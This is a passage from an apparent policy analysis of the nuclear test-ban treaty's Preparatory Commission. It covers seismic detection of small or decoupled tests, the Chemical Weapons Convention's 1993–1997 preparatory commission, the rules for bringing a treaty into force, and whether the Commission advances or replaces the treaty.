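The network can miss a small explosion, or record one without enough detail to identify it. The Lop Nur dispute is about identification, because the instruments did register something. At such low magnitudes, only the nearest stations can distinguish the shear waves from background noise, so analysts cannot make the comparison they rely on to identify the source.

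A tester can weaken the signal further by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls, so less of the energy enters the rock as seismic waves. The calculation is simple:

apparent yield = actual yield ÷ decoupling factor

Liang takes the decoupling factors from the 2012 National Academies study. The highest on record, in a salt dome, was 70. For hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, the study's estimate was only 20 to 40.

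| Actual yield | Apparent yield in hard rock | Apparent yield in salt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 2.5–5 tons | 1.4 tons |
| 500 tons | 12.5–25 tons | 7 tons |
| 1,000 tons | 25–50 tons | 14 tons |

Dando's estimate of tens of tons is therefore consistent with a muffled explosion of several hundred tons or more, if there was an explosion at all. But a tester cannot know in advance how much a cavity will muffle the explosion, and if it muffles less than planned, the test could be detected.

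The military value of such tests depends on their size. The study found that a state could use tests below 100 tons to check the safety of a weapon or develop a simple low-yield one. With tests between 100 tons and a kiloton, it could pursue better designs for the explosive implosion that sets off a bomb. An experiment barely above the treaty's limit would teach it much less. A state could also cross that limit by mistake. Chalmers and Wingo cite declassified American intelligence about a Chinese experiment in 1993 that went out of control, though it released far less energy than a bomb is designed to release.

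Better analysis can lower the threshold. Earthquakes or explosions at the same place send waves along the same path, so their recordings look alike. With a technique called waveform cross-correlation, a computer can use an old recording to find similar signals too faint for an analyst to notice. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, argues that this technique can now recover events that the data centre missed in 2020. Liang cites a report by two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who thought that old recordings from known test sites might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less. The technique would help less at a site where no state has tested before.

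The United States is also trying to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that runs its nuclear weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada for this purpose (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the alleged Chinese method.

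Floyd said that the treaty's mechanisms could address smaller explosions once it is in force. Inspections, which are unavailable until then, would help, but they are also limited. Chalmers and Wingo estimate that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion if its yield were above about 100 tons. If the 2020 event was an explosion of only a few tens of tons, an inspection might not have settled the dispute.

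### Voluntary measures at the test sites

Governments could learn more by visiting the sites where suspicious work happens. China, Russia and the United States all maintain their old test sites, and the American one hosts subcritical experiments, which can look much like very small nuclear tests from outside. Several proposals would reduce the doubt about what happens at these sites.

- **Notices.** Ajudeonu and colleagues want the three countries to tell each other the purpose and scope of subcritical experiments. The treaty already provides for voluntary notices of large chemical explosions.
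- **Nearer seismometers.** Yeaw says that China rejected stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.
- **Observers with radiation detectors.** Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested in 2023 that the three countries observe each other's subcritical experiments and check that no chain reaction took place.
- **Reciprocal visits.** These could begin at weapons laboratories and extend to the test sites.

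According to the Arms Control Association, non-governmental experts proposed measures of this kind to the ratifying states in 2005, but some governments dismissed them as premature.

China has recently become an unexpected supporter of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. In October 2026 CNN reported that China had raised the idea in meetings with American officials that year, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), added that the two sides had also discussed test sites, but only informally and mostly around meetings of the five nuclear powers. Reuters could not confirm the report, and no agreement on visits had been reached by early December.

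Permanent seismometers would probably add the most because they record every day, while a visiting observer can confirm that one experiment was lawful but learns nothing about the next tunnel or the following week. Visits would be easier to arrange, though, and a government could stop them at any time. Neither measure needs the treaty to be in force, and the Secretariat could lend instruments and trained staff if the three countries wanted a neutral party.

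### Whether the Commission caused the restraint

The five recognized nuclear powers had all stopped testing before the Commission existed, three of them by 1992, France in January 1996 and China that July. They stopped because of national moratoriums and, for France and China, the approaching treaty. At most, the Commission may have helped keep them from testing again.

Another explanation is that the United States has a selfish reason to keep the ban, with or without a monitoring network. Its weapons laboratories have data from more than a thousand tests and can maintain its warheads without new ones. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts say that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and gain a chance to catch up.

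That explanation doesn't fit China well. China has carried out only 45 tests and is rapidly enlarging its arsenal, so it would learn more from each new test than the United States would. Something else must be keeping it from testing openly.

One possible explanation for why states uphold the test ban is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. In 1995 its parties agreed to extend it forever, partly in return for a promise of a test ban by 1996. A Chinese or American test would break that bargain with almost every government in the world. The record fits this account well, because the only states known to have tested since the ban opened for signature in 1996 are India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

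The test-ban treaty could explain the record equally well, since the same three states never signed it. Only Israel helps distinguish the two explanations, because it signed the test ban but stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has not openly tested. This is only slight evidence for the test ban, since Israel has another reason not to test. It refuses to say whether it has nuclear weapons, and a test would show that it does.

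India and Pakistan are evidence against giving the Commission much credit for the halt in nuclear testing. Both declared moratoriums after their 1998 tests and have kept them for 28 years without signing the treaty or joining the Commission. North Korea's tests show that detection does not deter a government that wants the world to know it has a bomb.

If the network matters, it should matter most to a state that wants to test secretly. The American charge against China is evidence of such deterrence only if it is true. In that case, China dug a cavity and accepted a small, less useful explosion because it feared being caught. America's own sensors would have caused some of that fear, so the Commission could not claim all the credit.

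The Commission's effect on the dispute is easier to establish. The public American case rests on data from a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the Commission's network, so Norwegian seismologists could examine the signal within days and say that it proved little. If the only evidence had been secret intelligence, other governments would have had to choose whether to believe Washington or Beijing.

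## Reaching entry into force: the chemical weapons commission of 1993–1997

Unlike the test-ban treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has entered into force. States began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993 and the same day adopted the Paris Resolution, which created a preparatory commission in The Hague (the chemical commission). The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and the OPCW took over from the commission the following month. The test ban's negotiators borrowed much of the Paris Resolution, but not the convention's entry-into-force rule, which required ratification by any 65 states.

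### Two budgets and a trigger

The chemical commission had 162 member states and a staff led by Ian Kenyon of the United Kingdom. At their first session, in February 1993, the members agreed that if the head of the staff came from a developed country, the OPCW's first director-general should come from a developing one. This settled one likely dispute over the handover four years early. José Bustani of Brazil became director-general in 1997.

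The members of the OPCW Preparatory Commission planned its work in two phases, according to the *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). In the first, a core staff of 123 would draft rules and prepare for inspections. The second would begin when the 65th state ratified the convention and last 180 days, until it entered into force. The commission would hire most of the new organization's staff only in this second phase.

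The second phase could have begun as early as July 1994, but the 65th ratification came more than two years later. If the chemical commission had recruited inspectors for the earliest possible date, it would have had to pay them to wait. Its core budgets totalled 115.5 million guilders over the whole period, and the second phase added 30.4 million. Together they came to a little over $80 million at the exchange rates of the time, much less than the test-ban Commission now spends in a year.

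The last six months were hectic. In early January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses. The staff had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were using three quarters of them. The staff had also opened a laboratory and equipment store near The Hague. The authorized staff rose to 229 posts, but only 175 were filled by 11 April. Many members also paid late, and in mid-April 97 of them still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders for the second phase, or 37% of its budget.

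The test-ban Commission could not have saved money by waiting in this way. The OPCW mainly inspects sites that governments declare, so it needed trained people and portable equipment. The test ban also needs hundreds of permanent stations, which take years to build.

### The 180 days and the Senate

By September 1996, 63 states had ratified the convention, but not the United States or Russia, the two signatories with declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. The US Senate was due to vote on 12 September. *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force* (1996), an editorial in the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, reported that well over two thirds of senators appeared to support the convention. Then Robert Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, sent the majority leader a letter that praised the goal of eliminating chemical weapons but set conditions the convention could not meet. Republican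 senators would have had to reject the convention or embarrass their candidate, so the White House asked to postpone the vote.

Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October, which began the countdown to entry into force. From then on, delaying ratification had definite consequences. State Department spokesman Nicholas Burns said that the United States would be assured a seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council if it ratified promptly, but would have to abide by decisions made without it if it ratified late. John Holum, who headed the American arms control agency, warned that allies would have to restrict their chemical trade with the United States, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). He said companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

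The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) treats this as evidence that a flexible entry rule can put more pressure on doubtful states than a rigid one. The deadline probably explains the timing of the vote better than its outcome, since enough senators seem to have supported the convention the previous September. The first President Bush's administration had negotiated it, the main chemical industry association supported it, the presidential election was over, and Dole himself endorsed it the day before the vote.

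Still, the deadline gave supporters an argument they lacked in the 1999 test-ban debate. A senator who voted against the test ban knew that the treaty could not enter into force without the United States, so rejecting it would not shut the country out of anything.

Another 22 governments, including China's, also hurried to ratify within the 180 days, bringing the total to 87. Russia missed the date and ratified in November 1997, soon after Pakistan and Iran. Its government expected to spend $3.3 billion on destroying its stockpile and had not yet submitted the convention to parliament in September 1996.

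The rule was also risky. If the US Senate had refused consent, the OPCW would have opened without either of the two countries that had declared stockpiles. One of them, the United States, was expected to pay the largest share of the OPCW's budget.

### The handover and what it left unsettled

The convention took effect on 29 April, but its first conference did not open until 6 May. To cover the gap, the chemical commission had asked the Netherlands to apply the draft headquarters agreement provisionally. The conference then had to act in the right order. For example, it needed the Executive Council's recommendation to appoint a director-general, so it had to elect the council first.

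The conference decided on the transfer on 14 May, and OPCW's *Preparatory Commission* lists the decision among its official documents. The chemical commission had drafted a protocol to pass its assets, debts, contracts and records to the OPCW, protect the accrued benefits of staff who moved there, and appoint a liquidator to close its remaining accounts. It had also arranged a lease on a new headquarters, still under construction, and the conference had to confirm the lease.

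The paperwork for inspections was much less complete. The Paris Resolution had listed 23 sets of draft rules, agreements and guidelines, of which the chemical commission finished ten. It produced a confidentiality policy, safety rules for inspectors and guidelines for inspecting plants that destroy weapons. It also settled many details of the declarations in which states would report their weapons. For instance, a state had to round its national total of each chemical up to the nearest tonne, give the weight of individual munitions in kilograms, and list every storage site.

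Members could not agree on a list of approved inspection equipment, several model agreements for inspected sites, or some procedures for challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of another's territory. They also disagreed about who would pay for verification, how to report national totals of industrial chemicals, and how to treat plants that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin. The chemical commission took all its decisions by consensus, so one objection could keep an item open for years. It even left the OPCW's staff regulations and 1997 budget to the first conference.

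About 60 issues remained unresolved after that conference, according to *The CWC Paris Resolution* (Feakes and Kenyon, 2000). They did not stop the OPCW from working. States began submitting declarations in May, and inspectors made their first visits in June, five months after their training began. Some questions that diplomats had debated for years became easy once inspectors had practical experience, and others turned out not to matter.

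Kenyon was judging the results of his own work, but the early inspections support him. However, the chemical commission had added 46 issues to those in the Paris Resolution, and 24 of them were still unsettled by 2000. The conference had formally settled 12, and ten had been settled in practice. States had also raised ten new issues, mostly about the chemical industry. The United States failed to submit its industry declaration for the first three years, and other governments began to argue about how the OPCW chose industrial sites to inspect.

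This is only partly reassuring for the test-ban Commission, whose inspection manual is still a draft. The OPCW could learn from its frequent routine inspections. But test-ban inspections would follow only suspicious events, so inspectors might have to use an untested procedure during a crisis.

### What one refusing state can do

The chemical convention's rule for entry into force gave no state a veto. Of the 160 states that had signed by September 1996, 96 would have had to withhold ratification to keep the convention from entering into force. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

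| Agreement | Ratifications required | Time from opening for signature to entry into force | What one refusing state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy agency's statute | 18, including three of five named powers | 9 months | Nothing alone, but any three of the five can block it together |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named powers and 40 other states | 20 months | Block it, but only if it is one of the three |
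| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 4 years and 3 months | Nothing |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | More than 30 years so far | Block it, if it is one of the 44 |

A long list is risky even if every state on it is likely to ratify. Suppose each of the 44 states has a 98% chance of ratifying and decides independently:

chance that all 44 ratify = 0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 41%

In reality the decisions are linked, which can make matters worse. Pakistan has been unwilling to sign before India, so India's refusal keeps both states out.

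A loose rule has the opposite weakness, because it lets a treaty start without the states that matter most. The atomic energy agency's rule is a good compromise, since it guarantees that some major powers take part but gives none of them a veto. A similar rule naming the five recognized nuclear powers would have allowed the test ban to enter into force in 2000, when Russia joined France and the United Kingdom in ratifying it. To withdraw in 2023, Russia would then have had to give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, whereas in fact it only had to revoke its ratification. But Russia might not have ratified in 2000 if that would have bound it before the United States.

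### Why the test-ban negotiators chose the strict rule

The test-ban negotiators knew the chemical convention's rule, and many wanted something similar. Japan suggested 30 ratifications, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. Sweden's draft required 40, including the five nuclear powers, and the United States also insisted on those five. Britain, Russia, China and at first France wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan as well. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that the chemical convention's rule could not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

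Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, describes how hard it was to write such a rule. Naming the three countries might seem to recognize them as nuclear powers, so negotiators looked for neutral criteria that would cover them. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula aimed only at the five and the three, but India, Israel and others objected. Jaap Ramaker, the chairman, then based the rule in his first full draft on the 37 states that would host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the planned network.

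China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor, and Russia wanted to be sure China would join. One senior European diplomat called the entry clause "Britain's Revenge". Weston, for Britain, hoped that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then hate to be the only one left outside. Instead, Pakistan voted for the treaty but refused to sign it.

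India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, warned the negotiators in July that countries insisting on India's ratification must not want the treaty to enter into force. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, had called the idea "self defeating" in a memo the month before. The United States preferred a more flexible rule but was preoccupied with inspections and did not press the point until it was too late.

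Ramaker believed that China and Russia would reject any draft without a strict clause, which could have sent the talks back to the beginning. Russia may have been bluffing. A former State Department official later recalled a memo in which Russia suggested that the five nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. But this is one person's recollection, and few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew of the memo.

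The negotiators also had several ways to soften the rule. Iran proposed requiring any 65 of the 68 listed states to ratify. The United States and Australia each proposed a conference after two years that could waive the missing ratifications, though the American version still required all five nuclear powers to ratify. Another suggestion was to let a state ratify on condition that the treaty would not bind it until a named rival had ratified too. This might have addressed China's and Pakistan's worries about India without letting India hold up everyone else, but nobody turned it into a formal proposal.

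### Ways round the Annex 2 rule

In 1995 Austria proposed a clause that would have let the ratifying states provisionally apply all or part of the test-ban treaty if it was still not in force after two years. The United States objected that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to impose an inspection on a suspected state that refused one. That objection still applies. The final text has no such clause, so states would now need a separate agreement to apply the treaty provisionally.

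The News International's *Towards non-proliferation* argues that provisional application by many states would make a violation more politically damaging. Carlson (2019) lists a narrower option, in which states would provisionally apply only Article I, the ban itself. This is the most practical form because it needs no inspectors, budget or council. It would turn a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose into a full duty not to test. But under the Vienna Convention, a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty, so the commitment would be weakest for a government that had decided to test.

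The test ban treaty cannot be amended until it enters into force, but a second agreement might achieve the same result. Koplow (2017), a legal scholar at Georgetown University, has drafted an "Implementing Agreement" that would bring the treaty into force among willing states. He cites as precedent the 1994 agreement that changed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before it took effect. The comparison is imperfect because the 1994 changes were meant to win over industrial countries that objected to the rules on seabed mining, whereas Koplow's agreement would go ahead without the states that object. Some parliaments might also have to ratify again.

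Carlson suggests that the ratifying states could instead declare that they no longer insist on all 44 ratifications. He argues that this would not amend the treaty or impose anything on states outside it. But every ratifying state would have to agree, because none of them consented to be bound without all 44 ratifications. Any of 179 states could therefore block the declaration, compared with the 44 that hold a veto under the current rule. An opponent could also point out that the negotiators considered a waiver conference in 1996 and left it out of the treaty.

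Even if this worked, it would achieve little at present. France and the United Kingdom would be the only nuclear-armed parties, and inspectors would still have no right to enter the Chinese, Russian or American test sites. Under the resolution of the CTBT States Signatories, the Commission would also close after the first conference of parties, and China, Russia and the United States would lose their seats in a body that relies heavily on their money and stations. Carlson recognizes that provisional arrangements would have to continue for their stations and contributions. A government that wanted to stop paying could easily use the change as an excuse.

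The test ban's entry into force would also put less pressure on the missing states than the chemical weapons convention's did in 1997. American chemical companies stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected the convention, but no comparable industry would suffer if the Senate continued to reject the test ban.

At a Washington event in 2011, Koplow presented four legal options, and the panel seemed to prefer the mildest, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That option was to drop "Preparatory" from the Commission's name and "Provisional" from the Secretariat's. One objection was that the change would be only symbolic and might suggest that supporters had given up on entry into force.

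The stronger remedies would be most useful if only one state were missing. Carlson gives the example of North Korea. He finds general agreement that a single country should not be able to hold up the treaty, but no agreement on what to do about it. The ratifying states could start by deciding which absences they would accept. A treaty without North Korea would still bind every other nuclear power, but Carlson thinks it highly unlikely that the ratifying states would go ahead without the United States.

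## Judging whether an interim body advances a treaty or replaces it

Under the Annex 2 rule, nine states are still keeping the test-ban treaty from entering into force after thirty years, and the Commission may be part of the reason. Every signatory already receives the monitoring data, and no state has openly tested since 2017, so a government might see little more to gain from the treaty. The Commission's supporters believe instead that a working system makes the treaty easier to accept.

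### The case for each view

In 1999 the treaty's opponents in the US Senate could argue that nobody knew how well verification would work, because most of the monitoring network had not been built. The network has since recorded six North Korean tests, which weakens that argument. It has also given scientists, station operators and tsunami warning centres in dozens of countries a reason to want it to last. If the politics changed suddenly, the treaty could enter into force with most of its stations already running.

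The Commission's work may also help keep states committed to the treaty before it enters into force. A state that has ratified may be free to abandon the treaty if entry into force is "unduly delayed". Carlson argues that this depends on whether the delay is defeating the treaty's purpose, not on how long it lasts. A network that already monitors for tests is good evidence that the delay is not defeating that purpose. A paper published by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a group of European research institutes, during President Obama's second term called the treaty more strongly embedded in international security than some treaties in force.

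The opposing case is that each success of the interim system makes it easier for states to do without the treaty. Sukeyuki Ichimasa, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, pointed out in *Early Entry into Force of CTBT for Future NPT Regime* (2008) that any signatory could use the data centre's products around the clock "without any condition". Ichimasa expected free riders to discourage the states that paid, and governments to lose their momentum for bringing the treaty into force. The Commission's staff and the diplomats who work with it also get used to the arrangement, and an "interim" body starts to look permanent, as DiNanno complained.

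If the Commission advances the treaty, we should see ratifications pick up as its monitoring network grows, and governments that objected to weak verification should drop that objection. If it replaces the treaty, we should see many states sign and use the data but not ratify, and governments begin to describe the data and the testing moratorium as good enough.

### Ratifications by year

The ratification counts in the table are based on the dates in the CTBTO's annual report for 2025, plus Tonga's ratification in 2026. They include Russia's 2000 ratification, which Russia withdrew in 2023.

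| Year | All states | Annex 2 states | Year | All states | Annex 2 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 0 | 2012 | 2 | 1 |
| 1997 | 7 | 2 | 2013 | 4 | 0 |
| 1998 | 18 | 11 | 2014 | 2 | 0 |
| 1999 | 25 | 13 | 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2000 | 18 | 4 | 2016 | 2 | 0 |
| 2001 | 20 | 1 | 2017 | 0 | 0 |
| 2002 | 8 | 0 | 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2003 | 11 | 1 | 2019 | 1 | 0 |
| 2004 | 12 | 1 | 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 6 | 0 | 2021 | 2 | 0 |
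| 2006 | 11 | 1 | 2022 | 6 | 0 |
| 2007 | 4 | 0 | 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| 2008 | 7 | 1 | 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009 | 3 | 0 | 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 2 | 0 | 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 | 2 | 0 | | | |

The timing of ratifications does not support the idea that a working network persuades states to ratify. Of the 36 Annex 2 ratifications, 26 came before the end of 1999, and the Commission certified its first stations in 2000. Those governments may have liked the promise of a network, but they had not seen one working. Between the end of 2002 and March 2019, the number of certified facilities rose from 47 to 297, and only five more Annex 2 states ratified: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam, Colombia and Indonesia.

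The slowdown is not evidence that the Commission replaces the treaty either, because hardly any states are left to ratify. Outside Annex 2, 147 states have signed, and all but Nepal, Somalia and Yemen have ratified. All 147 could have kept their seats and their data by signing alone, so if getting data without ratifying generally put governments off ratifying, we would expect many more of them not to have ratified.

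But most of these states gave up very little by ratifying, because they had already renounced testing as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The incentive argument is about states that might want to test. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France, the United Kingdom and Russia have ever ratified, all by 2000, and none has ratified since the network began to take shape. That fits the argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the others were waiting for the United States.

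Ichimasa's forecast was right about momentum, at least among the states that matter most, but has so far been wrong about the network and its funding. He warned that the network might go "down into the drain" along with future deterrence. When he wrote, more than 60 states had lost their votes, and the Commission had collected 74% of the contributions due for 2007. The network has since grown from just over 70% installed to more than 90%, and by 2024 states were paying about 95% of contributions on time, though the recent shortfall may yet prove him right about money.

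### Whether verification is what stops them

Most of the missing states cite reasons other than verification for staying out, so better verification probably would not win them over.

| State | Main reason given or reported | About verification? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Its legislature is still considering the treaty; outside experts think China is waiting for the United States | No |
| Egypt | Some states remain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the nuclear powers have not disarmed | No |
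| India | The treaty is unequal and leaves other countries' arsenals in place | No |
| Iran | No clear reason in 2025, but it objects to Israel's nuclear weapons | No |
| Israel | Missing stations and data in the Middle East, and the state of the region | Partly |
| North Korea | None; it refuses talks on limiting its nuclear programme | No |
| Pakistan | India has not signed | No |
| Russia | The United States has not ratified | No |
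| United States | It may need to test again, and others could cheat with very small tests | Partly |

India has objected from the start that the treaty is unequal, and building more monitoring stations would not address that objection. The Acronym Institute (1997), a British disarmament group, reported that India had refused to join what it called "an unequal treaty".

Israel comes closest to the case that the Commission's supporters have in mind. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, reports that Israel told a conference in September 2025 that strong verification in the Middle East was one of its main considerations. It complained that neighbours were slow to build their stations and that some stations supplied no data. Egypt and Iran are among the slow hosts, and they could remove part of Israel's objection by finishing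 their stations. Egypt, however, wants pressure on states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include Israel, so Egypt and Israel are each waiting for the other to act. Israel also said that its decision would depend on the overall regional situation, so it could still decline to ratify even if every station were running.

The American objection to verification has narrowed to very small explosions as the network has improved, but no network could remove it completely.

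American policy also provides the clearest evidence that the Commission can replace the treaty. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which Carlson summarizes, ruled out asking the Senate to approve the treaty, but it promised continued support for the Commission, the monitoring network and the data centre, and called on other nuclear-armed states to maintain a moratorium on nuclear testing. The administration wanted the network and other countries' restraint without the treaty. Carlson adds that some critics consider it politically and legally unsustainable to take the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify, though the United States has done so for more than 25 years.

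Still, the network cannot have caused the Senate's original refusal, because the vote came before the Commission had certified any stations. And for most of the missing states, the entry-into-force rule had already removed most of the reward for ratifying. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, it would join in the ratifying states' decisions, but it would gain no right to inspections and no binding promise from Israel. Free data can therefore weaken the incentive mainly for a state that expects others to follow it, and the United States is the best example. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has quoted the view that China would probably ratify if the United States did. NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, thought that the other Annex 2 states had little incentive to act without American ratification.

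The Commission could restore some of the reward for ratifying by withholding data from states that have not ratified. Some members have asked whether it should routinely share data before entry into force. Carlson thinks it should, since the system and the national experts who use it need practice with real events. Cutting off the United States, Russia and China would also risk losing their money and stations. A safer option is a reward from outside the Commission. Carlson suggests that countries exporting nuclear technology could make signing or ratifying the treaty a condition of supply. He concedes that this would be hard while the United States and China, two of those exporters, have not ratified.

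### What persuaded Tonga

Governments that have ratified the treaty often praise the network. In 2025 Germany called it "the smoke detector" that keeps the world safe. Governments that gave the network as their reason for ratifying are harder to find.

When Tonga ratified in July 2026, its ambassador, Viliami Va'inga Tōnē, spoke of the pain that nuclear testing had caused in the Pacific. The CTBTO's announcement describes years of diplomacy, including a visit by Executive Secretary Robert Floyd in May 2025 and meetings with Tongan leaders in September 2025 and April 2026. It does not mention the monitoring network, although the organization had good reason to advertise it.

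This suggests that the Commission can help the treaty simply by having someone whose job is to keep asking states to ratify. Ten states have ratified since Floyd took office in August 2021, compared with eleven during his predecessor's eight years. All ten are outside Annex 2, and most are small. In 2025 Floyd visited 23 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The annual report lists new data centres, station repairs, training and help with national laws as results of these visits. All of these are useful to an interim system whether or not the treaty enters into force.

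### Fourteen conferences

Conferences of ratifying states under Article XIV may agree on "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. Carlson notes that the participants have never settled what this phrase permits. He thinks it could cover bolder steps, but the conferences have only encouraged states to ratify.

The first conference may have worked as a deadline for ratifying, since only states that had ratified could take part in its decisions. It opened in Vienna on 6 October 1999. Six states ratified in the 12 days before it, including five on the Annex 2 list: South Korea, Bulgaria, Switzerland, Mexico and Romania. The conference closed on 8 October, and the US Senate rejected the treaty five days later.

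The later conferences had no visible effect of this kind. Since 2003 they have all taken place in September of odd-numbered years. Many states ratify treaties in September anyway, because leaders travel to New York for the General Assembly, so the Septembers of even-numbered years make a fair comparison. From 2003 to 2026, nine states ratified in Septembers with a conference and 11 in Septembers without one. A conference might still prompt a government to start a process that takes years, which this comparison would not show.

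The Article XIV conferences have also long drawn little attention. After the 2003 conference, the Acronym Institute wrote that months of negotiation over the declaration and hours of worthy speeches had been "barely visible on any significant political radar". At the 2025 conference, nearly 60 countries spoke, and El Salvador asked what message states were sending by giving speeches to a practically empty room. Two other high-level meetings on nuclear weapons took place the same week. CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025) reported only one new ratification since the previous conference, by Papua New Guinea.

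Between conferences, governments record their efforts to persuade others. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the record for June 2022 to May 2023 listed Russia and the United States among the countries that had approached Annex 2 states about the treaty, though neither is a ratifying state today.

The conferences have some use. China, Egypt and Israel all spoke in 2025, so they had to explain themselves in public, and Israel's complaint about missing stations is specific enough for others to act on. The final declaration also encouraged the states whose ratifications are missing to report the practical steps they were taking. The ratifying states could go further and publish a list of who had answered, but they mostly repeat their appeal for ratification. In September 2025 the Philippine foreign secretary called for ratification "without delay and preconditions", and The Brussels Times' *EU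 urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) quotes the EU using almost the same words eleven months later.

### An interim commission that outlived its organization

In the case of the Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization, temporary arrangements did replace a treaty. Governments created the commission in Havana in March 1948 to prepare for a new body that would oversee world trade. The charter they had just negotiated covered tariffs, employment, commodity agreements, investment and business cartels. Twenty-three countries had already agreed to cut tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they began to apply provisionally in January 1948.

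The charter never entered into force. Many American businesses disliked it, some because they thought it too protectionist and others not protectionist enough, and in December 1950 President Truman's administration stopped asking Congress to approve it. GATT had no organization of its own, so the Interim Commission's staff worked for GATT instead. This arrangement formally lasted until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, by which time GATT had 128 members.

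GATT probably made it easier to abandon the charter, since governments already had the tariff cuts they wanted most. The provisional terms also suited members because they had to apply many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and some of the resulting exemptions lasted for decades. Governments eventually created a permanent organization under a new treaty that left out most of the charter's provisions on employment and cartels.

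The Commission is a poorer substitute for its treaty than GATT was for the trade charter, because GATT's members had made binding promises to each other, while a signatory of the test-ban treaty owes only the narrow duty not to defeat its purpose. Governments are also still asking for the test ban after thirty years, whereas they gave up on the trade charter within three years.

Some supporters of the test ban have proposed ways to cope with the delay. *CTBT passing the test*, a 2006 issue of the journal of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, included an argument for maintaining the moratorium on nuclear testing as a de facto test-ban treaty. In 2011, a writer on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk argued for dropping "preparatory" and "provisional" from the official names, because the monitoring system could deteriorate while the treaty was not in force.

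The trade case also shows that replacing a treaty need not be a disaster, since GATT's members cut tariffs a great deal in those 47 years. The harm depends on what the substitute leaves out, which for the test ban is inspections and a permanent legal obligation.

### Biological weapons experts with no system to run

The Biological Weapons Convention had technical preparation for verification but no interim body. It has been in force since 1975 but has no verification system. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts studied 21 possible measures, such as declarations and inspections, and concluded that some of them, especially in combination, could strengthen the convention. Negotiations on a verification agreement began in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk, and the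 talks collapsed. Tibor Tóth, who later headed the test-ban Secretariat, had chaired both the expert group and the negotiations.

Participants at the 2018 meeting summarized in *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* blamed a lack of resources as well as the overloaded mandate. They thought negotiators needed to test inspection procedures and revise them to fix any problems. Some said verification for the convention was dead.

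The failure of the biological weapons talks is a reason not to blame the Commission too quickly. The United States walked away from those talks even though nobody had free biological monitoring data that might have made an agreement seem unnecessary. The talks also left no working system behind when they failed, whereas the test-ban network survived the Senate's vote. But a running system might not have rescued the biological talks, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, while an underground explosion sends out waves that other countries can record.

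### Why thirty years of one case cannot settle it

Nobody can know how the Commission has affected the treaty's chances of entering into force, because that would require comparing the past thirty years with the same years without the Commission. The nine states whose ratifications the treaty still needs are a poor substitute for that comparison because their decisions are linked. Their nine refusals may amount to only four or five independent decisions.

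Both views also predict much of what happened. Suppose that the absence of any Annex 2 ratification since 2012 had a 95% chance of occurring if the Commission holds ratification back, and an 85% chance if it helps but hostile politics gets in the way. Someone who began with an open mind would then conclude:

chance that the Commission holds ratification back = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

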